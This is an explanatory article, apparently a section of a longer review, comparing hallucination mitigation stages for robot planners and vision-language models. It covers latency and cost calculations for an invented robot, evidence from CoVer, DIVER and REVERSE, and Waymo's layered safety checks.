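The choice often depends largely on how much access a developer has to the model. Chakraborty and colleagues divide methods into white-box, which use the network's weights or internal vectors; grey-box, which need token probabilities; and black-box, which need only the output. A developer who rents a planner that returns plain text can use only black-box methods, which rules out the first three stages and most of the fourth.

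The table compares typical methods, and every stage has exceptions.

| Stage | Access | One-off cost | Cost per decision | Added delay | Typical loss | Hallucinations it can reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Weights | New labels and a training run | None | None | Some familiar tasks get worse; needless refusals | Ignored instructions; absent objects, if the data covers them | Closed-loop, mostly with feasible instructions |
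| Training objective | Weights | A training run, long for reinforcement learning | None | None | Forgetting; excess caution | Absent objects in text; ignored instructions; unsafe movements | Descriptions for DPO; mostly closed-loop for the rest |
| Architecture | Weights | Usually a large training run | None, or several refinement passes | None to about 70 ms | Fewer alternative routes | Physically invalid movements; confusion of similar objects | Closed-loop for action heads; questions for encoders |
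| Generation at inference | Token scores or internal vectors; sometimes only movements | None, or hours on several processors | Often a second pass | Almost none to about double the time | Imprecise movements; more "yes" answers | Absent objects in descriptions; ignored instructions | Mostly descriptions; a few closed-loop tests |
| Outside information and checks | Often outputs only | Rules, a database or a trained verifier | Extra proposals and the check | Milliseconds to several seconds | Valid plans rejected | Whatever the check tests for | Closed-loop for movement verifiers; descriptions for retrieval and consensus |
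| Asking or refusing | Outputs; often token probabilities | Hours of labelling | A person's attention | Seconds or more when the robot asks | Needless questions and refusals | Absent objects and ambiguous requests, if the model shows doubt | Closed-loop for asking; mixed for refusing |

### A robot with 200 milliseconds

The prices and times for the robot in this example are invented. It makes five decisions a second for eight hours a day:

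5 × 3,600 × 8 = 144,000 decisions a day

Each decision has to be ready in 200 ms. One pass through the model takes 120 ms, so two passes in sequence would take too long, at 240 ms, but two in parallel might fit. Counterfactual Action Guidance, which compares the movements with and without the instruction, took about 1.6 times as long as the ordinary policy when both passes ran in parallel. At that ratio, the robot would need about 190 ms, leaving about 10 ms for everything else.

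Even when a verifier is very fast, generating the movements for it to compare takes time. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoVer, which scores how well a movement matches the instruction. Generating one proposed movement with the robot policy π0.5 took 56 ms, two took 84 ms, four took 138 ms and sixteen took 445 ms. Scoring added only 7 or 8 ms in each case. If its times grew by the same ratios, the invented robot would have time for two proposals (about 187 ms with the check) but not four (about 304 ms).

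The small verifier in *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes about 1 ms for the check itself, compared with 743 ms for a verifier built on a vision-language model. Simulated robots also succeeded more often with the small verifier, in 54.7% of attempts compared with 50.1%. But it reads the policy's internal vectors, so it is a white-box method.

The designer could also let each decision cover 400 ms of movement. Two passes would then fit easily, but the arm would react more slowly if someone reached into the drawer.

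Money is a separate question. If retraining and a second pass prevent the same number of mistakes, retraining becomes cheaper after N decisions:

N = extra one-off cost of retraining ÷ charge per decision that it avoids

If retraining costs $6,000 and the second pass costs $0.00005 per decision, N is 120 million. One robot takes 833 working days to make that many decisions, while a fleet of 100 takes a little over eight. Suppose the developer replaces the base model every six months and has to retrain each time. A robot that works every day makes about 26 million decisions in six months, so retraining saves money only with a fleet of five or more.

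The assumption of equal benefit matters a lot. The second pass costs this robot $7.20 a day, so if the retrained robot broke two more $5 plates a day than the robot with the second pass, retraining would never pay for itself.

Because the robot makes so many decisions, even a low rate of false alarms would also interrupt it often. A check that wrongly stops the robot in 0.1% of decisions would stop it 144 times a day.

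### "Intervene early, because later fixes treat symptoms"

This argument has three premises:

1. Hallucinations originate in the training data or the training process.
2. Changing the training removes the cause.
3. A later fix leaves the cause in place and therefore works less well.

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) makes a similar distinction for text-only models, calling changes to data and training "prevention" and corrections to an output "mitigation". But it lists three causes in the data, three in training and four at inference, including ambiguous context and the way the system picks tokens. For cars, Wu and colleagues trace ghost objects to developers who integrate a model without robust grounding or verification. So the first premise is true of only some hallucinations.

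It fits the visual shortcut best, because robots learn that habit from their demonstrations. But something in the scene still has to trigger the habit. When Fang and colleagues removed the object the robot had learned to pick up, average success on the new instruction rose from 20% to 40% across the three policies they tested, with no change to the policies themselves.

The second premise is too strong. APT, a two-stage training method from Xu and colleagues, was designed to prevent the shortcut. It helped, but the robot still failed most of the time when the instruction named a different object from the one in training.

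A change in training can also make the habit worse. Fang and colleagues randomly hid the instruction during fine-tuning, the usual way to prepare an image generator for guidance. With guidance switched on, the resulting policy succeeded in 3.7% of one group of tasks, compared with 24.4% for the ordinary policy without guidance. This was presumably because the fine-tuning gave the robot more practice at acting without instructions.

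The argument depends on the third premise, which Kwok and colleagues tested fairly directly. They expanded a robot dataset by having a language model reword its instructions, then used the larger dataset both to retrain the policy π0 and, separately, to train CoVer while leaving π0 unchanged. With CoVer, the robot generates five movements for each of eight rewordings of the owner's instruction and carries out one that CoVer scores highly. All the tests used deliberately awkward instructions. The table shows success rates in simulation, in percent.

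| System | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar scenes with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5 | 29.7 |
| π0 retrained on reworded instructions | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| Retrained π0 with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

The late fix beat the early one by about 12 or 13 points in both settings. The paper's main reported gain, 22 points in familiar scenes, is larger because it compares the second row with the last, where the system had both fixes.

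Calling a late fix symptomatic is also less of a criticism when the output is an action, because a blocked action does no damage.

The argument still holds for missing skills. In DIVER's simulated navigation tasks, π0 never succeeded. Park and colleagues tried five methods of selecting among 16 proposals at each step, and the success rate stayed at zero with all of them. Choosing among bad movements doesn't help, so π0 needs training for these tasks.

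### "Intervene at inference, because it is cheap and reversible"

CoVer works at inference, but it must be trained first. Kwok and colleagues estimate that their approach took 3.8 times the training computation of the base policy, compared with 16 times for retraining on the reworded instructions. Writing the eight rewordings also takes about 11 seconds at the start of each task, during which the robot is idle.

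A developer can switch off a verifier or change a threshold in a minute, while undoing a training run means going back to an older model. But the actions a system has already taken can't be reversed. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate, and that a machine in the physical world can't hit refresh afterwards.

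The argument also depends on a fix built for one model working on another. Kwok and colleagues attached RoboMonkey's verifier, which had improved the robot policy OpenVLA, to π0, and success in familiar scenes fell from 41.5% to 7.5%. They attribute the drop to two mismatches. The verifier was trained on OpenVLA's movements, and it scores single steps, whereas π0 produces whole stretches of movement. A developer who upgrades the policy but keeps the old verifier could easily make the robot perform worse.

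There is still a case for trying inference methods first when the model already has the skill, because the trial is quick and the developer loses little if it fails. But the trial has to happen in a simulator or a padded test kitchen, where the model's mistakes are also reversible.

### Whether interventions add up

Simply adding two gains can give a success rate above 100%, so it's better to work with failures. If two fixes act independently, each should remove the same share of failures whether or not the other is present:

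expected failure rate with both = (rate with A × rate with B) ÷ rate with neither

For CoVer and the reworded training data in familiar scenes, this gives a failure rate of 56.0 × 43.0 ÷ 58.5 ≈ 41.2%, or a success rate of about 59%. The actual success rate was higher, at 65.5%. In unfamiliar scenes the formula predicts about 72%, but the actual rate was 62%. The two fixes may mostly prevent the same failures there, those in which odd wording misled the policy.

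Fang and colleagues' real-robot test suggests the opposite for unfamiliar tasks. Guidance alone raised successes from 3 to 8 out of 40 attempts, and so did a single demonstration of each new task. If the two effects were independent, using both would produce about 12 successes, but the robot had 20. Perhaps the demonstration supplied some of the skill and the guidance made the robot use it. Forty attempts is a small sample, though.

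So there is no general discount or bonus for combining stages. A designer has to test the combination.

Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, designed a training change and an inference change to work together. Their method, REVERSE, teaches a model to flag its own doubtful phrases and then try again:

1. Rules and a language model turn correct answers about images into wrong ones. The dataset has 6.8 million question-answer pairs, of which 2.9 million are wrong.
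2. Special markers show where each key phrase begins and whether it ends as "confident" or "doubtful".
3. Training leaves the words inside doubtful phrases out of the loss. The model learns to put the marker after a false phrase without learning to write the phrase.
4. During generation, the system checks the probability of the doubtful marker. If it exceeds a threshold τ, the system goes back to the last confident phrase and samples again with more randomness.
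5. After ten failed attempts it goes back to the start of the sentence. It can also add a hint to the prompt that lists the suspect phrases. After 50 attempts it gives up and reports that it couldn't correct the problem.

The threshold is tiny because the model rarely assigns the doubtful marker much probability, even after a false phrase. The next table shows how results for LLaVA-1.5 7B change as τ falls. Coverage is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions, and the last three rows give accuracy on a separate set of questions.

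| Measure | No REVERSE | τ = 0.003 | τ = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucination | 36.4% | 30.4% | 10.2% |
| Coverage | 51.0% | 52.2% | 26.9% |
| Questions with a false premise | 17.1% | 31.8% | 29.4% |
| Questions the image can't answer | 10.7% | 26.9% | 58.8% |
| Visually difficult questions | 39.5% | 31.5% | 18.7% |

The default setting works fairly well for descriptions, reducing hallucinations without reducing coverage. The strict setting removes most of the remaining hallucinations, but the model mentions about half as many real objects. It also answers fewer than half as many difficult questions correctly as the original model did. The strict setting is no better than the default at rejecting false premises, which the robot needs to do when the kitchen has no dishwasher.

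Training alone barely changed the share of descriptions with a hallucination (36.4% to 36.3%). Resampling, which needs the markers that training provides, lowered it to 30.5%.

All of this evidence comes from description and question-answering tasks. Timing might also be a problem for a robot, because the system went back at least once in 63% of descriptions and can make up to 50 attempts. An average delay is a poor guide to whether such a method will meet a 200 ms deadline every time.

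### Nine steps for the dishwasher robot

Chakraborty and colleagues offer a design procedure with nine steps. Here it is for the robot in the kitchen with no dishwasher:

1. **Describe the model and the access to it.** The planner is a rented vision-language model that returns only text.
2. **Choose a test setting close to the real one.** Real kitchens are expensive, but a simulator may have no steel-fronted cupboards that look like dishwashers.
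3. **Identify failure modes.** These come from hard constraints, from the preferences of the people affected and from probing the model with varied inputs. The robot might open an absent dishwasher, put dirty knives in a drawer or ask about every fork.
4. **Match each failure to a characteristic.** The absent dishwasher is a failure of compliance. The drawer and the questions are failures of desirability.
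5. **Pick a metric for each.** The designer could count plans that use absent objects, tasks that end as the owner wanted, and questions per task.
6. **Choose the level of access the method will use.** Step 1 leaves only black-box methods.
7. **Decide whether to detect hallucinations, reduce them or both.** Chakraborty and colleagues recommend both where safety is critical, and a robot carrying knives qualifies.
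8. **Choose a type of method.** A program could compare every object in the plan with an object detector's list, return any mismatch to the planner, and have the robot ask the owner after a second mismatch.
9. **Build it and test it** with the metrics from step 5.

The order is sensible because it makes the designer define failure before choosing a remedy, but the procedure leaves the hardest choices open. It includes delay and money among the possible metrics for planners without specifying how many needless questions are worth one avoided mistake, or how rare mistakes must be before the robot can enter a home. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that step 8 is mostly a matter of experiment. The procedure also starts from a given model, so a designer could complete all nine steps without asking whether a different model would have detected that the dishwasher was missing.

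If a robot must decide within 200 ms, step 1 should consider that deadline as well as access, since the deadline can rule out just as many methods.

### What one deployed system combines

Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company's own accounts show a system that intervenes at most of the stages. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers the training side:

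- **Data:** An AI critic flags poor driving in recordings from the road. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains on them.
- **Objective:** The driving model also learns by reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions.
- **Architecture:** A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data. A slower vision-language model handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. Waymo then trains smaller models to imitate the large ones, which are too big to run in the car.

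Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts more weight on outside information and checks. Detailed maps give the car a record of the road that doesn't depend on what the cameras can see that day. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. The vision-language model gives only high-level hints, so other components have a chance to catch its mistakes. Waymo limits the model to this role because it found such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning on their own.

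Neither post mentions contrastive decoding or anything like it, and neither explains when a car asks a person for help.

Waymo reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the validation layer or any other stage contributes. In the posts, Waymo doesn't report how often the validation layer blocks a trajectory or misses a bad one. It also makes a commercial case against rivals that rely on cameras alone or on a single end-to-end model.

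The checks may also be less independent than they sound. Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the critic from the same foundation model, so all three could share its blind spots, even though Waymo says the critic keeps the driving model from evaluating itself. The onboard validation layer is separate but also uses AI, so its fixed physical limits and the lidar are probably better protection against a mistake the learned components share.
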